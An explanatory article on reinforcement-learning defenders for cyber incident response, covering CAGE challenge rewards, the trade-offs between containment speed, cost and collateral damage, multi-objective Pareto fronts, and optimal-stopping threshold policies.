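# Learned policies for cyber incident response: trading off containment speed, cost and collateral damage

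## What an automated defender decides, and the terms needed to follow it

Cyber incident response is the work of containing an attack on a computer network, removing the attacker and restoring normal service. In most organisations, analysts in a security operations centre do this work. They read alerts from across the network, judge how serious they are and decide what to do. Automated incident response gives some of those decisions to a program called the *defender* (many papers call it the blue agent). The *attacker* (the red agent) is the person or program trying to compromise the network. Much of the recent research trains defenders by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical score. Official warnings in 2026 about faster attacks have made the subject more pressing. The field is still young, and in 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown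 University, reported with the Alan Turing Institute that it had found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

An automated defender's decisions are difficult because the strongest responses also stop legitimate work. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, describes shutting down compromised machines as a common but drastic response that was key to halting the WannaCry attack of 2017.

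### One intrusion, minute by minute

A wholesale company has 40 people in its accounts office, all on one network segment. An order server that 120 sales staff use all day is on another segment.

At 09:02 someone logs in to an accounts clerk's laptop with the right password, from a country where the company has no staff. The clerk may be travelling, or someone may have stolen the password. The defender can keep monitoring, which disturbs nobody. It can analyse the laptop by looking more closely at its files and the programs running on it, which takes a few minutes of computing time and perhaps of an analyst's time. It can also suspend the account, which would stop a thief but would lock out the clerk if the login was legitimate.

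At 09:06 two alerts arrive from a colleague's workstation. A program is contacting every other machine in the office, one after another. An intruder looking for the next target would do this, but so would the company's IT staff when taking inventory. The defender can stop the program, though the colleague might lose an unsaved file. It can also isolate the workstation by cutting its connections to everything else, which is more likely to stop an intruder but leaves the colleague unable to work.

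At 09:11 the workstation opens an administrator's session on the order server. Blocking all traffic between the accounts office and the servers would close this route in seconds, but it would also stop 40 people from sending invoices. Isolating the order server would prevent the intruder from using it to go further, but the sales staff couldn't use it either. Rebuilding both machines from a clean image would remove whatever the intruder installed, but it would take the order server out of service for perhaps two hours and lose any data that isn't backed up. After any of these actions, the defender has to decide when to lift the block or reconnect the machine.

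### The response ladder

The response options can be ordered by how disruptive they are. *Escalation* means moving to a more disruptive response, and *de-escalation* means returning to a less disruptive one. In *CAGE Challenge 4*, a public competition run by the defence research partnership TTCP, entrants train defenders for a simulated military network in which each action has a duration in time steps.

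| Action | What it does | Steps in CAGE Challenge 4 | Whom it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects alerts | 1 (automatic) | Nobody |
| Analyse | Examines one machine closely | 2 | Nobody |
| Remove | Stops malicious programs on one machine | 3 | The machine's user, slightly |
| Block | Cuts traffic between two zones | 1 | Everyone who works across the boundary |
| Isolate | Cuts one machine off | Not offered | Everyone who uses that machine |
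| Rebuild ("Restore") | Returns a machine to a known good state | 5 | Everyone who uses that machine, until it is back |

The order of actions in the middle of the disruption ranking depends on the machine. Isolating one workstation is less disruptive than blocking an office, but isolating the order server is more disruptive. Blocking an office is also among the quickest actions on the list and one of the most disruptive, so disruption does not rise with the time an action takes.

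Those durations matter because the attacker's actions take time too. In CAGE Challenge 4, an attacker who has found a weak service needs at least four steps to exploit it, two to gain administrator rights and two to stop the service, eight in all. The defender can't cancel an action or start another until the current one ends, so if it starts at the same moment as the attacker and analyses, removes and then rebuilds, it needs ten steps. If it skips the removal, it needs seven.

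A defender may skip a gentler action because it does not always work. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (2025) explains that in the second CAGE challenge, removal works only against an attacker without administrator rights. Rebuilding works against any attacker, but it disrupts the machine and the defender loses points. The CAGE Challenge tutorial *Control Traffic Between Zones* calls blocking risky because users lose remote services, and notes that a phishing email can still let the attacker into the zone behind the block. A separate action reverses the block.

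*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) argues that CybORG, the simulation software behind the CAGE challenges, offers fewer actions than human operators have.

### Three quantities to keep low

*Containment* is any action that stops an intrusion from spreading. Containment speed is how soon that happens, naturally measured in minutes from the attacker's first foothold until the attacker can reach no more machines. Defenders on a live network don't see the foothold happen, so they usually have to measure from the first alert. CSET argues that what ultimately matters is whether defenders act before the attacker achieves the goal. Its example is HermeticWiper, malware that destroyed data on Ukrainian computers in February 2022. Engineers had analysed it within hours, but it was still disabling machines at least a month later.

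*Response cost* is the staff time, computing and recovery work an organisation needs to carry out an action. Hours of work are a convenient unit. *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026) measures cost only by execution time, which may be a few seconds for isolating a machine and several hours for a forensic examination. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) gives a time of around half an hour for scanning the affected systems and updating their configuration.

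*Collateral damage* is the harm a defensive action does to legitimate users and services, and it is measured well in user-hours of lost service. Isolating the colleague's workstation for an hour loses one user-hour, blocking the accounts office for thirty minutes loses 20, and taking the order server away from 120 people for two hours loses 240, not counting the effect on customers. Simulators use rougher units. CAGE Challenge 4, for example, deducts points whenever a simulated user fails to do local work or to reach a service.

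No action on the ladder minimises containment time, cost and collateral damage all at once. Monitoring takes little work and disrupts no one, but it doesn't contain the intrusion. Every action that does contain it takes away a login, a program, a connection or a machine, and an intruder with a stolen password is using the same ones as the staff. The defender can reduce the disruption by finding out which account or program is hostile, but investigating takes work and gives the attacker more time. Blocking the whole office at 09:06 is quick and takes almost no labour, but it cuts off 40 people. A full forensic examination would avoid cutting them off, but it would finish after the intruder had reached the order server.

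Decoys come closest to an exception. A decoy is a fake service that legitimate users have no reason to touch, so it doesn't disturb them. Any contact with it is a clear sign of an attacker, but a decoy helps only if the attacker tries it.

### Rulebooks and learned policies

A *policy* is a rule that gives the defender's next action, or the probability of each action, from what it has observed. Traditionally, it is a fixed rulebook that experts write in advance, with rules such as "if a machine scans its neighbours, isolate it". Staff can read the rulebook and predict what it will do. Hammar objects that experts have to configure every rule, which is slow and error-prone, and that the rules do not adapt when attacks change.

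A learned policy is produced by training. The program starts by acting more or less at random, receives a score after each step, and adjusts its internal parameters to make actions that led to better total scores more likely. It learns a rule such as "isolate after the second alert" only if following it leads to better total scores in the training environment, since nobody writes the rule by hand.

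A recent test shows that learning does not guarantee a better policy. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) ran automated attacks on a network of 37 virtual machines for two hours at a time. The defender could shut machines down or isolate them. For each step a machine was shut down, the defender received a penalty equal to the machine's availability rating, on a scale from 1 to 5. The penalty for each step of isolation was half that. Machines the attacker controlled added a separate penalty, the attack cost.

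Against an attacker that explored widely, with simulated staff at work on the network, a defender that did nothing lost 10,875 points. A handwritten rule that acted on every alert lost only 2,050 to the attack but another 10,107 to reduced availability, so it did worse than doing nothing. A learned policy trained without false alerts did worse still, losing about 14,270. A second learned policy, which differed in having been trained with false and missing alerts, lost about 8,600, though its results varied widely from run to run. Two people with experience in log analysis faced the same attacker and lost 2,875 on average. The handwritten rule was crude, and one that waited for a second alert might have lost fewer points.

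### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The *state* is the true condition of the network, meaning which machines the attacker controls and how far the attacker has got on each. At 09:06 the state might be "laptop and workstation taken, order server untouched". The defender never sees the state, only an *observation*, such as the login record and the two alerts. Its *action* is whatever it picks from the ladder, including continuing to watch.

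Even small networks have many states. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, model an industrial plant with three supervisory computers and two water tanks. Each computer can be undiscovered, discovered, scanned, exploited, or inspected for a way to control the tanks, and each tank is either normal or corrupted. Together with the attacker's latest move, this gives 7,500 states. The defender observes counts of data packets on different parts of the network, and normal operation also changes these counts.

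The *reward* is the number the defender receives after each step of training and learns to maximise over time. Some papers reverse the sign and write it as a cost to minimise. In Le and Stadler's plant, an exploited computer adds 1.5 to the cost per thirty-second step, a corrupted tank adds 10, and resetting one computer adds 2. A reset therefore adds less than leaving an exploited machine alone for a minute, but it has no benefit if the machine was clean. *Zero Trust-Enabled Adaptive Incident Response using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits its reward similarly, into a security part that penalises the attack's progress and an operations part that penalises excessive isolation and interrupted service.

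*Discounting* determines how much later rewards count. A number γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward once for every step of delay. With thirty-second steps and γ = 0.99, a loss one hour away counts for about 30% of its full value. With γ = 0.9 it counts for almost nothing, so a defender trained that way would be unlikely to disrupt the accounts office now to prevent a theft at ten o'clock.

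The *belief* is the defender's current probability that the attacker controls the network, or one machine in it. Bayes' rule updates it with each observation. Suppose that just before 09:06 the defender gives the workstation a 5% chance of being in the attacker's hands, and that a real intruder would set off an alert in 60% of time steps. For the false alarms there is a measured figure: Nyberg and colleagues found that, with simulated users active, each attack step they tracked produced a false alert in 3.3% of time steps. After one alert the belief becomes

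$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.60}{0.05 \times 0.60 + 0.95 \times 0.033} \approx 0.49$$

and a second alert raises it to about 0.95. A step without an alert would instead have lowered it from 5% to about 2%. The jump to 0.95 assumes that the two alerts are independent evidence. If one harmless inventory scan set off both, the defender is far more confident than it should be.

### The formal model

Most of this research puts these pieces together as a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the defender sees only the observations. A POMDP consists of

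- a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$ and a set of observations $O$;
- a transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- an observation function $Z(o \mid s', a)$, the probability of observing $o$ after arriving in $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s, a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a starting belief $b_1$.

Here the belief $b_t$ assigns a probability to every state, and the chance that the attacker holds the workstation is the sum over all states in which that is so. After each action and observation the defender computes

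$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s \in S} T(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s),$$

scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The sum allows for what the attacker may have done in the meantime, and the factor $Z$ weighs the new evidence, as in the workstation example. The defender's problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected discounted total $\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$. The belief holds everything in the history that bears on this choice, so the policy can take the belief as its only input.

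Hammar notes that a finite model has an optimal policy under mild conditions, but that computing it is PSPACE-hard. In practice, exact solutions are feasible only for small networks. Updating the belief also takes a lot of computation, because the work grows with the square of the number of states. Le and Stadler approximate the belief with 500 sampled guesses at the true state and use reinforcement learning to search for a good policy.

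### Simulators, and attackers who react

Training requires far more attacks than any organisation could allow on its own network, so it happens in a *simulator*, a simplified software model of a network under attack. One of Le and Stadler's training runs covers five million steps, and their methods settle on a policy in about an hour of computing. The same run would take almost five years on their emulated plant, where real attack tools run against real software and each step takes thirty seconds.

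A POMDP also treats the attacker's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment. A real attacker may notice that the defender isolates a machine after two alerts, and slow down to avoid the second one, or set off false alarms on the order server so that the defender shuts it down. Each side's best policy then depends on the other's, which makes the problem a game. The usual solution is an equilibrium, a pair of policies, each the best reply to the other.

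## Putting security, cost and disruption into one reward

A reinforcement learner maximises a single number, so whoever writes the reward has to put security, response cost and collateral damage on one scale. The weights set how much lost service the defender will accept to get an intruder off a machine, even if nobody considered that trade-off explicitly. The second CAGE challenge (CAGE-2) is a good example because many studies use it to train agents and its reward fits on one line.

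### The CAGE-2 network and its reward

In CAGE-2 the defender protects a small company network that supports a factory. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) counts 13 machines in three subnets separated by firewalls. The first subnet has five user hosts, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server. The attacker tries to reach and disrupt the operational server.

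*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the rules. The attacker starts every episode with root access (full administrator rights) on one user host, and the defender can never remove that access. One scripted attacker, B-line, knows the network layout and takes the shortest route. Another, Meander, tries to take over every machine in a subnet before moving to the next. A third does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise a quiet network. At each step the defender picks one of 145 actions, most of which apply a basic move (analyse, remove, restore, or place one of several kinds of decoy) to one machine.

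The reward at each step is

$$R = -0.1\,(H - 1) - S - B - 10\,I.$$

$H$ and $S$ are the numbers of hosts and servers, respectively, on which the attacker has root access. Subtracting 1 from $H$ leaves out the attacker's permanent foothold. $B$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step, and $I$ is 1 if the attacker successfully disrupts the operational server. The best possible total reward is zero.

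The first two terms in CAGE-2 penalise the defender only for machines where the intruder has root access, not those where it has an ordinary user's rights, although summaries often describe them as penalties for "compromised" machines. Analysing hosts, removing the intruder and placing decoys also carry no penalty, so a defender that catches the intruder before it gains root access loses no points. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Automated Resilient Cyber Defence* (O'Driscoll, Hagen and colleagues, 2024) lists the same 0.1 penalty for the three operational hosts as for office computers, although Kiely and colleagues describe those hosts as necessary for the network to function.

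### The exchange rates

| Event | Points lost | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds root access on a host for one step | 0.1 | |
| Attacker holds root access on a server for one step | 1 | Ten hosts for one step |
| Defender restores any machine | 1 | One host for ten steps |
| Attacker disrupts the operational server once | 10 | Ten restores, or one host for 100 steps |

If the attacker has root access on a user host and would stay there without going further, restoring the host deducts 1 point and avoids a penalty of 0.1 per step. The restore therefore raises the total reward only if the attacker would otherwise have stayed for more than ten steps. In the shortest version of the challenge, which lasts 30 steps, the penalties avoided by a restore in the last ten steps can't make up for the deduction. On a server, they make up for it after a single step.

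Discounting can change whether restoring a host is worthwhile. With γ = 0.99, the break-even point is still between ten and eleven steps. With γ = 0.9, the total penalty for a host that the attacker controls forever is $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ point, so restoring it never yields a gain.

The attacker does go further, so restoring the host is worth its penalty if it has more than a one-in-ten chance of preventing one disruption of the operational server. That chance depends on the attacker, and because the foothold is permanent, a restore may only delay the attack. The defender's behaviour therefore depends on the attacker as well as the penalties, but the penalties determine what the defender will tolerate once it has learned how the attacker moves.

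The least convincing weights are those for restores, because the reward deducts 1 point for restoring either a user host or the operational server. In the wholesale company described earlier, an outage of the order server loses 120 times as many user-hours as an equally long outage of one workstation. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of machines to warn that rewards can accidentally make very different situations equivalent. Its guidance came from a workshop with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government.

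The single penalty also has to represent both the work of restoring a machine and the harm to its users. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the penalty for one step of disrupted service, but it is the same whether or not anyone was using the machine.

### A separate term for disruption

Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, split the reward into four terms:

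$$r_t = -\sum_{c}\sigma(c) + \sum_{b}\beta(b) - \kappa(a_t) - \phi(a_t, s_t).$$

They use it in Cyberwheel, a simulator from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. The defender can place a decoy, isolate a host or do nothing.

| Term | What it counts | Values |
|---|---|---|
| σ, attacker progress | Each attack step that succeeds | Lose 1 for finding machines, 2 for scanning ports, 5 for further discovery, 10 for moving to another machine, 20 for gaining higher privileges, 50 for disrupting the target |
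| β, productive defence | Good outcomes | Gain 10 for catching the attacker, 15 for diverting it into a decoy or blocking a move, 25 for protecting a critical asset |
| κ, action cost | What the defender does | Lose 1 for isolating a host, then 0.1 per step; lose 0.1 per step for a decoy; recurring costs stop at 1.5 per step |
| φ, collateral disruption | Unnecessary harm | Lose 10 for isolating a host that the attacker doesn't control |

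The last term depends on the true state $s_t$ as well as on the action. Isolating a host subtracts 1 point from the reward if the attacker was on that host and 11 if not, whereas a restore in CAGE-2 subtracts 1 in either case.

A rough calculation shows how much that matters. Assume that isolating a compromised host is certain to block one move to another machine. The defender avoids a loss of 10 and gains 15, a benefit of 25. If $p$ is its belief that the attacker controls the host, and the small recurring costs are left aside, isolation pays when

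$$25p > 1 + 10\,(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above about 31%. Without the disruption term the condition is $25p > 1$, and 4% is enough. The accounts-office workstation stood at 5% before its first alert. A defender trained without the term would have had reason to cut it off at that point, on no evidence at all.

φ misses part of the collateral damage because it penalizes only mistaken isolations. Isolating a clean machine incurs a penalty of 10 whether one person or 120 people use it. Isolating a compromised machine incurs no penalty, although its users also lose service. The deduction for failed user work in TTCP's fourth CAGE challenge measures disruption to users more directly.

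A separate reward term for the disruption a defender causes also makes it possible to report that disruption separately, but Doppalapudi and colleagues don't. They report how often the attacker moved to a new machine, how often it disrupted its target, and how often its actions failed or hit a decoy. Their best defender, a language model, kept disruption of the target at zero on a network of 1,010 hosts, but none of these rates measures how many clean hosts it isolated.

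### Where the prices could come from

One option is to base the reward on downtime. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* penalises each recovery action by the number of minutes it takes. *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference* (2026) multiplies an action's duration by the number of components still awaiting recovery. If one machine needs 10 minutes and another needs 60, repairing the quick one first gives 2 × 10 + 1 × 60 = 80 component-minutes, while the opposite order gives 130. The defender therefore has a sensible reason to do easy repairs first. But the sum is unweighted, so a test machine counts as much as the order server, and an organisation that needs the server back first would have to add weights.

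Ratings of how critical each machine is could supply the penalties in the reward. Nyberg and colleagues based their penalties for shutdowns and isolation on availability ratings from an outside party, which also designed the functions of their test network. The same party rated every class of machine for confidentiality and integrity, and those two ratings set what the defender loses when the attacker can read and write data on the machine. If a machine is rated 5 on all three, the defender loses 10 points per step while the attacker controls it and 2.5 (half its availability rating) while it is isolated, so isolating it is clearly worthwhile. If a machine is rated 1 for confidentiality, 1 for integrity and 5 for availability, the defender loses 2 points per step while the attacker controls it and 2.5 while it is isolated, so the defender does better to leave the attacker there unless the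 attack is likely to spread. That may well be right for a public timetable display, but it is a strong conclusion to draw from a five-point scale, since the people who gave the ratings may not have meant a 5 to count five times as much as a 1.

Many reward values rest on expert judgement, and the evidence for these is weaker. Bates and colleagues list the values in Yawning Titan, an abstract simulator from a British defence research programme. The agent loses 10 points for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, and gains half a point for doing nothing. The penalty for compromised machines applies only when the attacker holds more than 30% of the network. Bates and colleagues found no clear justification for these values. Hicks and colleagues recommend that designers document why each value reflects an operational requirement. They also recommend keeping rewards simple, which experiments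 with sparser rewards (covered later) partly support.

Prices need not stay constant during an attack either. *DeepStage* (2026) deals with long campaigns that move through recognisable stages, and uses

$$R = \alpha_k R_{\text{security}} - \beta_k\,\lambda\,C(a).$$

$C(a)$ is the operational cost of the action, λ is the general weight on that cost, and the weights $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ depend on the stage $k$. As the attacker gets closer to stealing data, α typically rises and β falls. If α doubles and β halves, the defender will accept four times as much disruption for the same gain in security. A security team might reason the same way about the accounts office at 09:02 and at 09:11. Stage-dependent weights also add two numbers to justify for every stage, and the defender has to judge the stage correctly from its alerts.

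### A language model as the author of the reward

In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4 to set the values in the defender's reward. They described Cyberwheel to the model, showed it a reward that human experts had written, and asked it to make the defender more "proactive". The network had 15 hosts, and the defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

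The experts' version deducted 20 points for placing a decoy and had no penalty for doing nothing. The model's first version reversed this by awarding 20 points plus a recurring 2 for a decoy and deducting 5 for doing nothing. The researchers then asked for a version that still penalized decoys. The second version deducted 5 points for either action, with slightly higher recurring penalties for doing nothing.

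The model also rewrote the values of the attacker's steps to represent an "aggressive" and a "stealthy" attacker. Disrupting the target counted for 50 points in the experts' table, 150 in the aggressive one and 15 in the stealthy one. In the stealthy table, recurring penalties were high relative to immediate ones. The attacker was the same script throughout, and only the penalties used to train the defender differed.

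Three defender rewards and three attacker tables gave nine combinations. The researchers trained a defender for each and ran it for 50 evaluation episodes of 100 steps. They then looked for the number of steps that the attacker's first disruption took longer than in 95% of episodes, so higher figures are better for the defender:

| Attacker table used | Experts' reward | Model's first version | Model's second version |
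|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| Stealthy | 13 | 13 | 18 |
| Aggressive | 10 | 12 | 15 |

The defenders' behaviour changed with the assigned costs. Under the experts' attacker table, the first version produced substantially more decoys than either of the others. Up to the first disruption, decoys made up 35.1% of its actions with the stealthy table and 39.5% with the aggressive one. The second version's share fell from 34.2% with the stealthy table to 22.4% with the aggressive one, so higher attack costs led to fewer decoys, which would have been hard to predict from the list of costs.

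Rewarding the defender for each decoy led to more decoys but never the longest delay. The second version did best in two of the three rows, which Mukherjee and colleagues take as a sign that rewards from a language model can work, but the evidence is thin. With 50 episodes, a 95% figure depends on the two or three fastest attacks, and a gap of three to five steps could easily be chance. The study also can't show whether a language model can write a reward that penalizes collateral damage appropriately, because none of the defender's three actions disrupts legitimate users.

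### What a weighted sum hides

Adding all the penalties into one reward discards information, however carefully someone chooses the weights. One of the leading CAGE-2 entries lost about 14 points on average in 100 steps against the B-line attacker. A loss of 14 could come from two results that a factory manager would regard as different: fourteen restores with no server lost, or one disruption of the operational server plus four points for restores and captured machines.

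The alternative is to keep the goals apart and look at the *Pareto front*, the set of policies that cannot improve on one goal without losing on another. O'Driscoll and colleagues traced one on an enlarged CAGE-2 network with nine user hosts and six enterprise servers. The first goal was the usual CAGE-2 score. The second was users' access, which they measured by counting the ports that a simulated user could reach on randomly chosen machines. They trained eleven policies, moving the weight from security to access in steps of 0.1, and ran each one for 1,000 episodes of 512 steps. These are five of the average results:

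| Weight on access | Security score | Access score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −687 | 2,360 |
| 0.5 | −873 | 3,662 |
| 0.6 | −1,159 | 4,817 |
| 0.7 | −1,754 | 5,181 |
| 1 | −4,577 | 5,498 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 0.6 doubles users' access and lowers the security score by 473 points, about as much as leaving one server in the attacker's hands for most of the episode. Raising it from 0.6 to 1 adds only 14% more access and lowers the score by another 3,400 points, so each unit of access gained loses roughly 26 times as many security points as before. Someone who saw these figures would probably choose a policy near the point where the trade-off worsens sharply, but someone who had to set the weight in advance could not know where that point was.

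The access measure is rough because the defender can raise the count by opening extra services itself, and a restore closes them again. Training is also noisy. The policies with weights of 0.1 and 0.4 each did worse on both goals than a neighbouring policy, so only nine of the eleven are on the Pareto front.

Trying many weights can still miss good compromises. Suppose one policy isolates everything and scores 10 for security and 0 for service, another leaves everything running and scores 0 and 10, and a selective one scores 4 and 4. None of them beats another on both counts, so all three are on the front. But if the two weights add up to one, the better of the two extremes always totals at least 5 and the selective policy always totals 4, so no choice of weights will pick it. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024)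 treats this as a fundamental disadvantage of weighted sums, which cannot find policies where the front curves inwards. *Multi-objective Model-based Policy Search for Data-efficient Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2018) points out that the scale of each goal also affects the trade-off. For example, measuring lost service in minutes instead of hours makes it sixty times as important unless the weight changes too.

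Another formula, Chebyshev scalarisation, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal result. In the example, with equal weights, the extreme policies each fall 10 short on one goal, while the selective policy's largest shortfall is 6, so it scores best. O'Driscoll and colleagues tried this formula and got marginally better results for some policies, though more of the policies clustered at the extremes. Standard value-based learning methods require scores that add up from step to step, but Chebyshev scores do not add up this way.

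Keeping several trained policies also lets staff change priorities during an incident. O'Driscoll and colleagues switched from the pure security policy to the pure access policy halfway through an episode, and the defender's behaviour changed accordingly. They also trained a single network to deliver whichever trade-off the user requested, but its results were much the same whatever the request, probably because the simulation was too noisy for the method.

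A front drawn against one attacker may not hold for another. Mujtaba and colleagues added database, front-end and authentication servers to CAGE-2 and deliberately left them out of the reward. The trained defender got the best score of the defenders tested, but it protected those servers hardly better than a defender that only monitored the network. The researchers then blended its policy, in varying proportions, with a second one that favoured those servers. When the attacker targeted the servers, protecting them soon meant a much lower original score. When it targeted other machines, the same protection lowered the score much less. An organisation choosing a point on the front is therefore also making an assumption about who will attack it. If it would rather not decide how much weight to give disruption in the reward, it can set a limit on disruption instead, an approach covered later.

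## When to escalate and when to stand down

Once an organisation has decided how bad a missed intrusion and a needless disruption would be, the defender still has to know how strong the evidence must be before it acts. If the defender makes a single yes-or-no decision, those two judgements fully determine the threshold. But during a real incident, it can also gather more evidence and act a minute later, and at some point it has to undo what it did.

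### A single decision

Let $L$ be the loss from missing an intrusion and $D$ the loss from containing a machine that was clean. If the defender's belief is $b$, leaving the machine alone has an expected loss of $bL$ and containing it has an expected loss of $(1-b)D$. Containment is the cheaper choice when

$$b > \frac{D}{D+L}.$$

A rule of this kind, which acts once the belief passes a fixed level, is a *threshold policy*.

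Suppose the estimated probability of an intrusion starts at 1% and each alert is ten times as likely during an attack as during normal operation. Each alert then multiplies the odds of an intrusion by ten.

| Alerts so far | Odds of an intrusion | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 2 | 100 to 99 | 50% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 99 | 91% |

If needless containment costs 20,000 euros and a missed intrusion costs 80,000, the threshold is 20% and the defender acts on the second alert. Lowering the cost of a missed intrusion to 5,000 euros raises the threshold to 80%, so the defender waits for the third alert.

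With alerts this strong, the cost estimates don't have to be precise. If needless containment costs 20,000 euros, the defender acts on the second alert for any $L$ between about 20,000 and 198,000. Weaker alerts would each change the defender's belief less, so errors in the cost estimates would matter more.

The formula ignores the service that users lose when the defender isolates a machine that really is compromised. If containment costs $D$ in either case, the condition becomes $bL > D$. With $L$ at 80,000, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%, and the defender still contains at the second alert. With $L$ at 5,000, the defender should never contain, because containment costs more than the intrusion.

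### The value of waiting

*Optimal stopping* is the branch of mathematics that deals with when to take a costly step while evidence keeps arriving. Its textbook problems include when to sell an asset and when to replace a worn machine. Hammar and Stadler (2022), in *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping*, apply it to a defender with one response, which is to block all outside access to a company's network. At each step the defender compares stopping (blocking) with continuing:

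$$V(b) = \max\left\{\, R^{\text{stop}}(b),\;\; R^{\text{continue}}(b) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(b')] \,\right\}.$$

$V(b)$ is the best total reward the defender can expect from belief $b$, and $b'$ is its belief after the next observation. The right-hand term includes the option of stopping later with better information. The single decision lacks that option, so leaving the machine alone means accepting the whole loss.

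More information is worth having only if it could change what the defender does. Take the belief of 50% after two alerts, with $D$ at 20,000 euros and $L$ at 80,000. Containing at once has an expected loss of 10,000. Suppose the defender could first run a test that detects 90% of real intruders and wrongly flags 10% of clean machines. A positive result would raise the belief to 90%, and a negative one would lower it to 10%, below the threshold. Acting on the result has an expected loss of 5,000 (1,000 from needless containment and 4,000 from missed intrusions), half as much as containing at once.

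But the analysis takes time, and there is a 50% chance that an intruder is active while it runs. It is therefore worth running only if an intruder would do less than 10,000 euros of extra damage before the analysis finishes, which is 1,000 euros a minute if it takes ten minutes. After a third alert it isn't worth running at all, because even a negative result would leave the probability of an intrusion at 53%, and the defender would still choose containment.

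Nguyen, Palani and Nicol (2022), in *A Model-Based Approach for Quantitative Decision-Making in Cybersecurity Incident Response*, extend this comparison to a whole network. Given the evidence so far, they compute the lowest expected impact of any containment plan. They then compute how low it could be if the defender first spent some of its remaining time inspecting machines, choosing the best machine and tool at each point. In an example on a model of a campus network, containing at once had an expected impact of 169 units, and inspecting first lowered this to 161.

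In the basic version of their model, the impact doesn't grow while the defender investigates. Another inspection can't make the expected result worse, so they derive the rule to keep investigating until the time or the options run out. The only time pressure comes from the deadline, which someone has to set. A model meant to decide between investigating and containing needs to include a loss for every step of delay.

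### Several responses of rising severity

Hammar and Stadler (2021), in *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping*, include such a loss and give the defender several responses instead of one. Their setting is a company network with a public gateway, which customers and attackers both use. An intrusion detection system, the software that raises alerts, monitors the servers. The defender has up to three responses and must take them in this order:

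| Responses left | Next response | What it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Revoke user certificates, which recovers accounts the attacker has taken over | Users' logins |
| 2 | Drop traffic from addresses that the detection system has flagged | Anyone using those addresses |
| 1 | Block all incoming traffic at the gateway | The whole service |

The model is a POMDP with very few states. Let $N$ be the number of responses needed to defeat the attacker and $n$ the number the defender has left.

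- The state $s$ is 0 before the intrusion and 1 during it, and there is a final state that ends the episode. In each thirty-second step an intrusion starts with probability $p = 0.01$, so it takes about fifty minutes on average to begin.
- The defender observes $n$ and three counts from the latest step: severe alerts, warnings and login attempts. How likely each combination of counts is depends only on whether an intrusion is under way.
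- The defender either continues or stops. A stop carries out the next response on the list. The intrusion carries on until the last stop, which ends the episode.
- Continuing earns $1 - 10s/N$ points, and stopping earns $50s/(4n)$.

With so few states, the belief is a single number $b$, the probability that an intrusion is under way. At each step the defender adds $p(1-b)$ to $b$, to allow for an intrusion that may have just begun, then uses Bayes' rule to update the result with the new counts.

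With three responses, or stops, the defender earns 1 point for every step without an intrusion and loses 2.3 for every step it lets an intrusion continue. During an intrusion, the three stops earn about 4.2, 6.3 and 12.5 points. Stopping when there is no intrusion earns nothing, so the defender immediately loses the 1 point it would have earned by continuing. This loss is the same for revoking certificates as for blocking the gateway, although the disruption is very different.

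A defender that looked only one step ahead would therefore take the more severe action first, blocking the gateway once the belief passed 6% and revoking certificates only once it passed 13%. A defender that looks further ahead accounts for the last stop giving up all future service. In the simplest case, where one response is enough, blocking the gateway by mistake forgoes about a hundred more peaceful steps on average, or roughly 100 points, while each step of delay during an intrusion loses 9. If the truth were certain to come out one step later, blocking would be worthwhile only above a belief of about 92%. Evidence arrives more slowly than that, so waiting loses more points and the best threshold is lower.

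### Why thresholds are optimal

Hammar and Stadler prove that the best policy has one threshold for each number of responses left:

$$\text{stop} \iff b \ge \alpha_n, \qquad \alpha_1 \ge \alpha_2 \ge \dots \ge \alpha_N.$$

The defender requires the least evidence for the first response on the list and the most for the last, as a cautious analyst would.

The argument is simplest for a single response, where the expected reward for stopping is a straight line when plotted against the belief. The best achievable reward $V(b)$ is a convex curve (it bends upwards) that never lies below this line. Such a curve can touch a straight line only along one unbroken interval, and stopping is optimal exactly where they touch. At a belief of 100% the defender gains nothing by waiting, so the interval runs from the threshold up to 100%.

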